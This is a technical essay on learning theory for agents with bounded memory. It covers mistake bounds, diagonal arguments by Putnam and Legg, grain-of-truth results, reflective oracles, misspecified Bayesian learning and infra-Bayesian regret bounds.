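A learner with more memory can easily handle all K-state worlds. Each world is a table that assigns every state one of two bits and one of K next states, so there are (2K)^K tables. For K = 4, that is 8^4 = 4,096.

Suppose a learner keeps a list of all 4,096 tables, predicts whatever the majority of them predict, and deletes those that turn out to be wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining tables, because the majority was wrong. Twelve mistakes would leave only one table, which must be the true world, so the learner makes at most 12 mistakes. Many tables produce the same bits, so the 4,096 tables generate only 48 different sequences, and a learner that takes a majority vote among these makes at most five mistakes.

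This class passes three of the four tests: it is finite, it contains the true world, and the bound on mistakes is small. It fails the fourth because the learner does not fit in the agent's memory.

A learner for this class needs far more than one extra state. Once a deterministic learner has stopped making mistakes, its state determines all its later predictions, which match the world's bits. The learner therefore needs a different state for each possible continuation. A learner for all four-state worlds needs at least 22 states, because two continuations are constant, two have period 2, six have period 3 and twelve have period 4.

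A world with K states can repeat any block of K bits. There are 2^K such blocks, so a learner needs at least 2^K states, or K bits of memory, to learn every such world. A world with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so learning all worlds of that size takes at least 1,024 bits of memory.

About 2K bits of memory are enough to learn any world with K states. Two different K-state worlds always differ somewhere in their first 2K bits, so a learner can store those bits, work out which loop they lead into and predict perfectly from then on. The learner also needs some memory for a few counters, so an agent with 10,000 bits can learn every world with up to about 4,900 states. Each of those worlds has only about 12 bits of memory. A theorist can still use the agent's memory limit to justify assuming a finite class of worlds, but for this kind of guarantee those worlds must have much less memory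 than the agent.

### Random predictions

A predictor that guesses by flipping a fair coin is right half the time on average, whatever the world does. If the rest of the predictor is deterministic, no other way of randomizing its guesses can guarantee better. The world can still track the predictor's state and output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so each guess has at most an even chance of being right.

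The coin flips have to be hidden from the world. Most computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a stored starting value, so a copy with the same starting value produces the same numbers. If the world runs such a copy, the predictor is again wrong at every step.

If the predictor also changes state at random, a copy can't track which state it is in. The world can only calculate how likely each state is, and recording those probabilities may take more than K states. Random state changes therefore block the construction, but they don't make the class learnable. For example, after correctly predicting a 0, a two-state predictor would have to stay in the same state if the world is all zeros and switch if the world alternates. Choosing at random can't make it reliable in both worlds.

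### Putnam's argument and Legg's theorem

Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's account, Putnam showed that a universal prediction method cannot meet two reasonable requirements: being computable and eventually predicting every computable sequence. If the method is computable, a program can run it, find a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2, output that bit and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it.

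Solomonoff induction avoids this proof at first by using a weaker kind of computability. Its hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output. A computer can approximate the probability of any sequence with estimates that rise toward the right value, but it can't determine how close they are. The weighted average of all these hypotheses has the same property, so it belongs to the same class as the hypotheses.

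To predict the next bit, however, the method has to divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one. As both estimates rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions can't be approximated from below. If they could, a program could emit 1s until it found that the predicted probability of another 1 had risen above 1/2, then emit a 0 and start again. This would produce a computable sequence on which the predictions never converge. Allowing weaker kinds of computability doesn't help, because a similar argument applies at each level. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can run must have assumptions that suit some worlds and not others.

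Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Every predictor fails completely on the sequence formed by inverting each of its predictions. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the inversion adds only a fixed number of bits to the predictor's program.

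Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

Legg also shows that a predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n need not be much longer than n bits. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough. This requirement on program length is much milder than the one on the number of states, because Legg allows the predictor unlimited time and storage. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and its program includes the number of them that never stop producing output, which no general procedure can calculate. Legg proves that for large enough n, which may mean only about 1,000 bits, no proof in a given consistent formal system can show that a particular predictor learns all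 these sequences.

Legg's result extends to limits on time and storage, as long as inverting a bit takes little of either. Limiting only the storage of the machine that generates the sequence makes the problem trivial, because a predictor with unlimited resources can learn any such sequence. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors.

Smith (2016), in *Prediction of Infinite Words with Automata*, follows this suggestion and finds that how a predictor can read its memory matters as well as how much memory it has. No finite-state predictor learns every repeating sequence. A predictor with K states fails on the sequence that repeats K + 1 zeros followed by a 1. During each run of zeros it must return to an earlier state, and it then cycles through the same states until the 1 arrives. If it predicted all the zeros correctly, every state in that cycle predicts 0, so it gets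 the 1 wrong.

A predictor with an unlimited stack still can't learn every repeating sequence if it can read only the top item and has to remove that item to see the next one. A predictor that can reread its stack without erasing it succeeds. It stores a guess at the repeating block, predicts that the input will match, and lengthens the block when the guess fails. A finite-state machine with several heads that read the input at different places can also learn every repeating sequence. Its internal memory is fixed, but the old input serves as unlimited external memory.

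*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) instead lets the predictor's memory grow with the complexity of the sequence. One measure of complexity is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of instructions that each join two earlier pieces. For example, 11 instructions can produce 256 copies of 1100, or 1,024 bits, by making 11, 00 and 1100 and then doubling the result eight times. Kosoy's algorithm is fast, unlike majority voting over a huge list. For n bits of complexity m, the number of mistakes it makes and the bits of memory it uses are each at most on the order of m log n.

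Kosoy gives a general condition for such bounds, based on the same counting as the majority vote. For a given measure of complexity, some predictor can keep its mistakes proportional to a sequence's complexity, up to logarithmic factors, if and only if the logarithm of the number of sequences with at most that complexity is also proportional to it, up to logarithmic factors.

A world can still make every prediction of Kosoy's algorithm wrong. The algorithm then makes n mistakes in n steps, so by Kosoy's bound the world's complexity must be at least on the order of n/log n. The sequences that defeat this algorithm are therefore close to incompressible by this measure, whereas repeating 1, 1, 0, 0 forever defeats the four-state predictor that repeats the bit from two steps back.

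### Two agents that model each other

A similar problem arises between two agents that are only trying to predict each other. Suppose each agent wants to learn the behavior of any opponent with up to four states. This includes opponents that ignore what the agent does and repeat a fixed sequence, so each agent needs at least 22 states. Each agent therefore has too many states to be in the class that the other can learn.

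Making both classes larger doesn't help. An agent needs at least 2^22 states, or about 4.2 million, to learn all opponents with 22 states. To learn all opponents with 4.2 million states, it needs a number of states with more than a million digits.

The agents don't have to consider every opponent of a given size, though. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that agents learn to predict each other's play if they know the game they are repeating, each acts optimally given its beliefs, and each agent's prior gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy. This last condition is called a grain of truth. Their behavior then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

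A small class can meet this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. One strategy has no set round. Whatever weights an agent gives these strategies, its best plan is also a strategy of this kind.

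This remains true if the class is finite. Suppose the set round can be any round from 0 to 8, or there may be none, which gives ten strategies. A nine-state machine can carry out any of them, including the agent's best plan, although working out that plan beforehand may take more memory. This class contains both agents and fits in a small memory.

However, Leike and colleagues point out that the condition fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An agent that might be facing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after a defection, but none of the original strategies does that.

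Adding the missing strategy may not solve the problem either, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If we add the first agent's strategy to the second agent's class, the second agent's beliefs change, which may change its best strategy. We then have to add that new strategy to the first agent's class, which can change the first agent's strategy. The process ends only if we reach a class that already contains the best strategies of agents that use it.

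### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues construct such a class for almost any game, but they give up bounded memory to do it. Their agents can query a reflective oracle, an idealized device that takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can also query the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case its answer can be random.

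Random answers remove the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, so that the program outputs 1 half the time.

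When a K-state predictor guesses by flipping a coin, the world that contradicts it can be a fixed sequence that a larger learner would predict perfectly. With a reflective oracle, the contradicting world is itself random, so a forecast of 1/2 is exactly right and no better forecast is possible.

The class consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing Bayesian agents that reason about the same class. These agents therefore have a grain of truth. The construction assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a computable rule for discounting later rewards.

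The class is infinite, and the oracle must be able to answer infinitely many questions. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, though Leike and colleagues describe one that a program can approximate. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k questions, stored as probabilities in steps of 2^(−k). It checks them by running the programs in those questions for k steps, and backtracks if it can't extend the answers consistently. For k = 10, there are about 10^30 possible tables of answers. Every stage is finite and every answer eventually settles, but the program can't detect when this has happened. An agent with fixed memory has to stop at some stage, and the theorems about the full oracle don't apply to the table it has at that point.

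A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a first player that repeats heads, heads, tails and a second that always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by playing tails, tails, heads. It doesn't try this because its prior gives high weight to environments in which any change of strategy leads to zero reward forever. The first player has a similar prior. Both priors include the truth, but neither player ever changes strategy, so neither learns that its belief is mistaken.

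Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules at the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

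### Embedded universal prediction

Meulemans and colleagues extend this work to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own actions, so the agent can learn about others by observing its own behavior. If it gives enough weight to universes in which its opponent is an identical copy, it can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A prior that favors short programs tends to support this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

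To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues introduce a second kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that a consistent version exists. It answers questions about a single predictor, which averages over all programs that can consult the oracle. The predictor therefore forecasts universes that contain agents using the same predictor.

This approach handles programs that run forever without producing output more naturally than reflective oracles do. A reflective oracle can assign the missing probability arbitrarily to either bit, whereas the new predictor leaves it out, as Solomonoff induction does. However, all the agents have to share the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Agents with reflective oracles can plan without limit, but neither kind of agent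 fits in a fixed amount of memory.

A grain of truth is again not enough for good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any set of deterministic policies, however poor, the agents can hold beliefs that make each policy seem optimal and that their experience never contradicts.

### The gap for bounded agents

In the online discussion *World-models containing self-models*, one participant argues that an ordinary computable agent should be able to learn a model of itself along with the rest of the world. In the participant's example, an action earns the agent a moderately large reward but disables it until the end of the episode. If the agent learns only what follows from each state and action, it never discovers that it will be unable to act, so it keeps planning as if it could. A second model that predicts each state from the previous one, without taking the action as input, would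 reveal the problem. It works by capturing a simple regularity in the agent's behavior, without simulating the agent's reasoning.

Another participant replies that a detailed self-model is much harder. For example, an agent that runs every 20-bit hypothesis for one second needs about 12 days. To predict the agent by simulating it, a hypothesis would have to do 12 days of computation in one second. Reflective oracles avoid this problem by giving even a weak agent direct access to the predictions of a stronger one. The participant sees no obvious equivalent for agents with limited resources.

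Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point in an interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Kosoy proposes using partial hypotheses, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

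## A Bayesian agent whose world is not among its hypotheses

An agent can lack a true hypothesis even if nothing in its world copies or opposes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the environment they reason about, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment. It may therefore be unable to store "a single valid hypothesis" about how the world works. It is odd to rule out hypotheses because they don't fit the observations if all of them are false.

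An agent may be able to store the true hypothesis in M bits but not use it. For example, it might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out only their rough consequences. It then couldn't apply Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that the hypothesis gives to each observation.

Lewandowski and colleagues make the difference in size precise. Their world consists of cells that all follow the same local rule and can carry out any computation together. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an endless grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next color depends on its current color and the colors of its eight neighbors. An agent is a pattern that occupies finitely many cells and receives its input from the cells around it. They prove that such an agent amounts to a finite-state machine in a partly hidden environment with infinitely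 many states.

An agent with ten cells of memory has at most 1,024 internal states, so it can't internally run a model of a pattern that takes 2,000 steps to repeat. A larger agent has a higher limit, but the grid always has room for longer patterns. An agent also can't observe the finest details or the fastest changes, because its inputs have a minimum size and each of its steps may take several steps of the world.

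Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent in this position does worse if it ever stops learning. Their proof uses an objective they define, which rewards behavior that is complex but predictable from the agent's past, so the result may not hold for other goals. And an agent that can't represent the exact truth may still have a hypothesis that is close enough.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

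Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6. The agent's loss on each flip is −ln p nats, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. If P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis, the average extra loss from forecasting with Q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations y. For the 0.6 hypothesis this is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 nats per flip. For 0.3 it is about 0.087.

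*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that the weights eventually concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin but starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it considers 0.6 about 790 times as likely as 0.3. From then on it forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.6 and loses about 0.020 nats per flip compared with forecasting 0.5. If someone keeps offering it tickets that pay $1 on heads for 59 cents, it buys them and loses an average of 9 cents on each. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, under conditions that also determine how fast the weights concentrate.

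Berk also found that the weights need not converge if several hypotheses are equally close. If the agent's hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, like the coin tester's, each flip changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, one side is typically ahead by about 100, so the odds are about 10^17 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. But the lead changes sides infinitely often, so the agent never settles on one hypothesis, even though it is almost always nearly certain.

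If the agent's actions affect what it sees, it can keep changing its mind even faster. Suppose it bets on each flip, and the coin lands on whichever side it picks only 40 percent of the time. It has two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent, whatever the agent bets. When it favors 60 percent, it bets on heads and sees mostly tails, which pushes it toward 40 percent. It then bets on tails and sees mostly heads. It always expects to win at least half its bets, but it wins only 40 percent of them.

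Each hypothesis in this example is right about only one of the two bets. The agent's model is therefore still misspecified by the definition in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), because no single hypothesis matches the true probabilities for every action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to agents that act. The weights concentrate on hypotheses that come close to the best fit for the actions taken so far, but the best fit can keep changing with the agent's behavior.

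### What a mixture still guarantees

A Bayesian agent has one guarantee that does not require a true hypothesis. As in the example of the 1,000-bit program, an agent that forecasts with the weighted average of its hypotheses can trail the best of them only by an amount that depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. With equal weights on N hypotheses,

agent's total loss ≤ best hypothesis's total loss + ln N.

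*Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) uses this bound for a finite class of forecasters. For the two hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6, ln N is 0.69 nats over the agent's lifetime, for any sequence of flips.

The argument from bounded memory works well here. An agent with 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1,001 hypotheses, so ln N is below 694 nats, or less than 0.0007 nats per flip over a million flips. The learner still has to store a weight for each hypothesis or find a shortcut. The bound also doesn't limit the best hypothesis's own loss, such as the 0.020 nats per flip in the fair-coin example.

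Whether a constant limit of this kind exists depends on how we score the forecasts. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that it exists only for losses with a property called mixability. For these losses, Vovk's aggregating algorithm achieves it. When the loss is −ln p, this algorithm is the same as Bayesian updating, as *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) notes.

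*Embedded Agency* notes that, despite the bound, the agent's probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. The survey adds that Hutter's agent AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor even if the world is uncomputable, but that the known results about its actions assume realizability.

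An agent can also have bad beliefs and still have a low log loss. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tests Bayesian updating on a standard statistical task, fitting a curve to scattered points. The hypotheses all assume that the scatter is equally large everywhere, but in the data it varies. As the data accumulate, the weights move to more and more complicated curves. The ln N bound doesn't prevent this, because a mixture of bad curves can still have a low log loss.

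The paper proposes slowing the agent's learning by raising the probability each hypothesis gives an observation to a power between 0 and 1 before updating. With a power of 1/2, seeing a head multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6 against the hypothesis that it has probability 0.3 by about 1.4 instead of 2. A method called SafeBayes chooses the power from the data, and in the paper's tests it does much better than standard updating.

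Agents that act have no guarantee of equally low regret. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider an agent that makes no assumptions about its environment, sees only the results of its own actions, and tries to match the best policy on a list. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, which is about four billion for 2^64 policies, so they call the situation "hopeless" for a list that is finite but large.

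### Failures that a larger class does not prevent

Berk's result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Otherwise, there may be no closest hypothesis to settle on. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to every possible coin bias between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads, by Laplace's rule of succession.

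Now suppose the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time. After the first 31 flips, 21 are heads, and the agent gives another head a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. It takes 11 of them to bring the probability of heads down to 1/2, and by the end of the run the agent gives tails a probability of about 2/3. The next 64 flips are heads. The agent favors the wrong side on about a third of all flips, or about 350,000 of the roughly one million flips in the first 20 runs. Predicting that each flip will match the previous one would produce 19 mistakes over the same runs, not counting the first flip.

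No fixed bias describes this coin, but Laplace's rule predicts it nearly as well as the best fixed bias does. Its average loss is about 0.64 nats per flip, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 1/2.

An agent that acts can fail even more badly when its environment is not among its hypotheses. A bandit is an environment in which the chance of each observation depends only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. Suppose action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the observations, which are 0s and 1s. The best policy is always to play X. Another policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks.

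In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the policy plays Y twice on average, and the average is at most about 2.2 for any bandit. The policy therefore has very low regret throughout the class. But in a world that produces 010101…, it plays Y forever and has the highest possible regret. A similar policy that tolerates a slowly growing number of exceptions also fails if the alternation is slightly noisy.

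Nobody would design such a policy. A Bayesian agent would not play Y in this example if it gave every finite sequence positive probability and were certain that its actions didn't affect the observations. But a regret bound for bandits doesn't distinguish a sensible policy from this one.

A wider class prevents this failure but not similar ones. Suppose the class contains every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A two-state machine produces 010101…, so the policy now has high regret on a member of the class. But we can change the policy's trigger to the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. This sequence never becomes periodic, so in every finite-state environment the chance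 that the observations keep matching it shrinks to zero. The new policy therefore has low regret on the whole class, but it still plays Y forever in the square-free world.

Of all these failures, only the loss on the fair coin comes from having too few hypotheses of the right kind. If the agent considers every bias from 1 to 99 percent in steps of one point, some hypothesis is within half a point of any coin in that range. For a coin close to fair, the loss is then at most about 0.00005 nats per flip. The doubling runs defeat even an agent that considers every possible bias, and the 010101 policy has low regret on every bandit, although both classes are uncountable. The square-free policy has low regret on finite-state environments of every size. A finite class can do better than these infinite ones, since a class containing only a fair coin and a strictly alternating one rules out the 010101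 policy.

A Bayesian agent that thinks its actions might matter can also fail. Suppose every observation of 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, and the observations spell out a message in Morse code: "Play Y until step 1,000, and the next 1,000 observations will be 0s." If the agent's prior makes such messages likely only when they are true, it follows the instruction. The message turns out to be false, and a new one appears with the same promise for step 10,000. The agent can waste a large part of its life this way, even if every hypothesis it considers allows it to recover from mistakes.

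### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A mistake about one part of the world can stop an agent from learning about another. Suppose each bit in a sequence is 1 with probability 0.8, and the agent has only two hypotheses. The first correctly gives the even-numbered bits probability 0.8 of being 1 but gives the odd-numbered bits 0.2. The second gives every bit 0.5. Compared with predicting from the true probabilities, the first hypothesis has an expected extra log loss of about 0.83 nats per pair of bits, and the second about 0.39. The agent therefore becomes certain of the second hypothesis, which is wrong about every bit, and never learns that the even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.8.

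A Bayesian agent whose world is not among its hypotheses can sometimes still predict well if its class of hypotheses is rich enough. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns that every bit in an even position is 0, even if the bits in odd positions follow no computable rule. But that method is uncomputable.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, instead lets a hypothesis leave the odd bits unspecified. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which each even bit is 1 with probability 0.8. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest, as if an adversary chose everything the hypothesis leaves open.

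Kosoy tells Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that averaging over the set instead would turn it back into an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, with guarantees only for environments that match the prior. With the worst-case rule, the agent gets at least the reward it was counting on as long as the true environment is somewhere in the set.

Sets make it much easier for a finite class to contain the truth. If a coin's bias is 0.6137, no bias with two decimal places is exactly right. But if the hypotheses are the 100 intervals from 0 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.02 and so on, at least one is true of any coin, even one whose bias drifts, as long as the bias stays within one interval. A true interval also stays true when its ends are rounded outward, whereas rounding a precise hypothesis usually makes it false. Sunehag and Hutter's laws also leave some features unspecified, but their agent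 combines laws into complete environments before it acts.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and gives a small example. One slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change within these ranges before every step, for any reason. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always plays the second machine and averages at least 0.4 per step. The two ranges form a single hypothesis, which takes four numbers to store. It covers uncountably many environments, including some with far more memory than the agent and some that run a copy of the agent.

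This agent doesn't learn. If the first machine pays 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the agent stays with the second, because the first machine's good results might not last. To learn, it needs at least one more hypothesis. Suppose it also has the hypothesis that the first machine's probability of paying never falls below 0.6. It can then play the first machine until the average payout is too far below 0.6 for chance to explain, and switch to the second for good. If the more favorable hypothesis is true, the agent probably never switches and averages about 0.6 or more. If only the original hypothesis is true, it averages close to 0.6 before the switch and at least 0.4 afterward. In both cases it gets about what the true hypothesis guarantees, or more.

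Aryal and colleagues also tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two machines. One gives a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds it also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior both had a median regret of 9.6, while a Bayesian agent that assumed 1 percent were risky had a median regret of about 610. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Worst-case reasoning protected the agent from a bad prior but made it too cautious in safe worlds.

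### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

Regret needs a new definition when a hypothesis leaves some of the environment's behavior unspecified. If V is the best average reward per step that the true hypothesis guarantees, the regret after T steps is TV minus the agent's expected total reward. In the example with two slot machines, V is 0.6 if the more favorable hypothesis is true and 0.4 otherwise. V is an easier target than the average reward of the best policy for the actual environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* why an easier target is necessary. If the environment can choose adversarially among many possible transitions, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

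*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gave the first bounds of this kind, for hypotheses made up of linear constraints. The regret grows as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory in which a finite class is useful.

Their learner works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the market's odds are the learner's forecast. If the odds conflict with a hypothesis, its bettor bets against them. The learner sets the odds so that the total money stays the same whatever happens. If the bettor for a true hypothesis could keep making a profit, it would eventually own more money than the market contains. Since that is impossible, the forecasts must come to agree with that hypothesis. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's rewards.

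For a class of |H| hypotheses, the total forecasting error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most

ln(2|H|/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2^64 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, that is about 48. This is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating, so making the hypotheses partial adds little to the cost of forecasting.

Good forecasts are not enough for good decisions. With the combination lock, a learner that always predicts that the next combination will fail is almost never wrong, but it may take a very long time to open the lock. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound therefore has a separate term for how hard it is to explore. The market also has to track every bettor's money, and no realistic memory can do that for 2^64 hypotheses.

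For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy use a finite cover, as the modified MERL does, and widen each set slightly, like rounding an interval outward. One of the widened sets then contains the true environment, and the market can run on the finite list. Having a finite list makes the learner possible to build, but the list is finite because of this covering, not because of a limit on memory.

Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to environments with S states in which an agent takes one of A actions at each of H steps per episode. The result of an action can be anything within a set that the agent has to learn. Over T episodes, the agent's regret is at most on the order of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew with T^(2/3) rather than √T. They don't give an efficient algorithm, and it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can reach √T in this setting.

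Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a narrower problem. Each action and each outcome is a point in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the average outcome to the action, and an adversary controls whatever the equations don't determine. For example, the equations might determine the average of one measurement but not of another.

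A simple version of the algorithm stores an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it treats as possible. It picks the action with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid, repeats that action for a block of steps and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The ellipsoid is too small at first, so the learner starts out optimistic. Over T steps, this version's regret grows as T^(2/3), while the regret of Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm, which runs in polynomial time, grows as the square root of T. They also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those extensions are unlikely to exist.

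If actions and outcomes have ten coordinates each, storing the ellipsoid takes 21² = 441 numbers. The simple learner also needs a running average and some counters, but it doesn't need a list of hypotheses or the full history. Its hypothesis class is uncountable, yet it needs far less memory than the betting market needs for 2^64 hypotheses.

Partial hypotheses don't make every class learnable. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a prediction problem in which each hypothesis allows several labels and the learner can name several. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class. In the last case, the learner may keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

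### What the worst-case guarantee allows

A policy can have low regret against every worst case and still choose foolish actions when conditions are better than that. Suppose again that action Y adds 1 to the loss, and that each observation of 1 now adds 10. The hypotheses set a lowest and highest probability of a 1 for each action. The policy that plays Y while it sees 010101… still has low regret on all of them. If a hypothesis limits 1s to, say, 99 percent, the pattern can't be expected to last. If it allows the adversary to produce only 1s, the adversary does more damage that way, because the 1s add 10 per step, while the alternating pattern adds an average of 5, plus 1 for the wasted action.

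Partial hypotheses do help with the square-free world. No finite-state machine produces the whole sequence, but one with 36 states can track the positions divisible by 4 or 9, which are always 0. One partial hypothesis is that these positions are 0 and the others can be anything. If an adversary puts 1s in all the other positions, the agent loses about 6.67 per step. If the agent's policy is to play Y whenever it sees the square-free sequence, the adversary can produce that sequence instead. The agent then loses about 6.08 per step from the 1s and 1 from the wasted actions, for a total of 7.08. The policy's regret is therefore about 0.41 per step, so a learner with low regret on this hypothesis can't make the mistake of following it.

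The guarantee is weaker when much of the agent's good luck is unexplained. Suppose an agent knows that touching a hot stove causes a loss of 1 and that everything else might cause a loss of up to 10 a day. On a lucky day, everything else causes a loss of only 2. If the agent touches the stove that day, its total loss is 3, still far below the 10 it was prepared for. A policy of touching the stove only on lucky days therefore has no regret, because the worst case contains no lucky days. The agent has learned that the stove burns, but it can satisfy the bound without acting on that knowledge.

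Supporters of the theory can reply that a regret bound doesn't require an agent to touch the stove either. A natural learning algorithm picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a good policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if that were worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis. An agent with a rich enough prior may also have to test the stove occasionally, since it can never be sure that touching it has no hidden benefit. This is a reasonable defense of particular algorithms, but anyone who makes it concedes that the regret bound alone doesn't guarantee sensible behavior. A stronger requirement might guarantee it, but it is unclear whether any agent could always satisfy the obvious candidates.

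Another possible solution is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be. An agent that expected other events to cause an average loss of at most 2 a day would have no loss left over for the stove. But the hypothesis has to specify the averaging period. "At least 35 of every 100 observations are good" is precise enough, but false in a world where good and bad observations come in runs of doubling length. Applying the same proportion to every 1,000 observations, or any other fixed number, also gives a false hypothesis, because some later run of bad observations will be longer.

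## Learners that add hypotheses as data arrive

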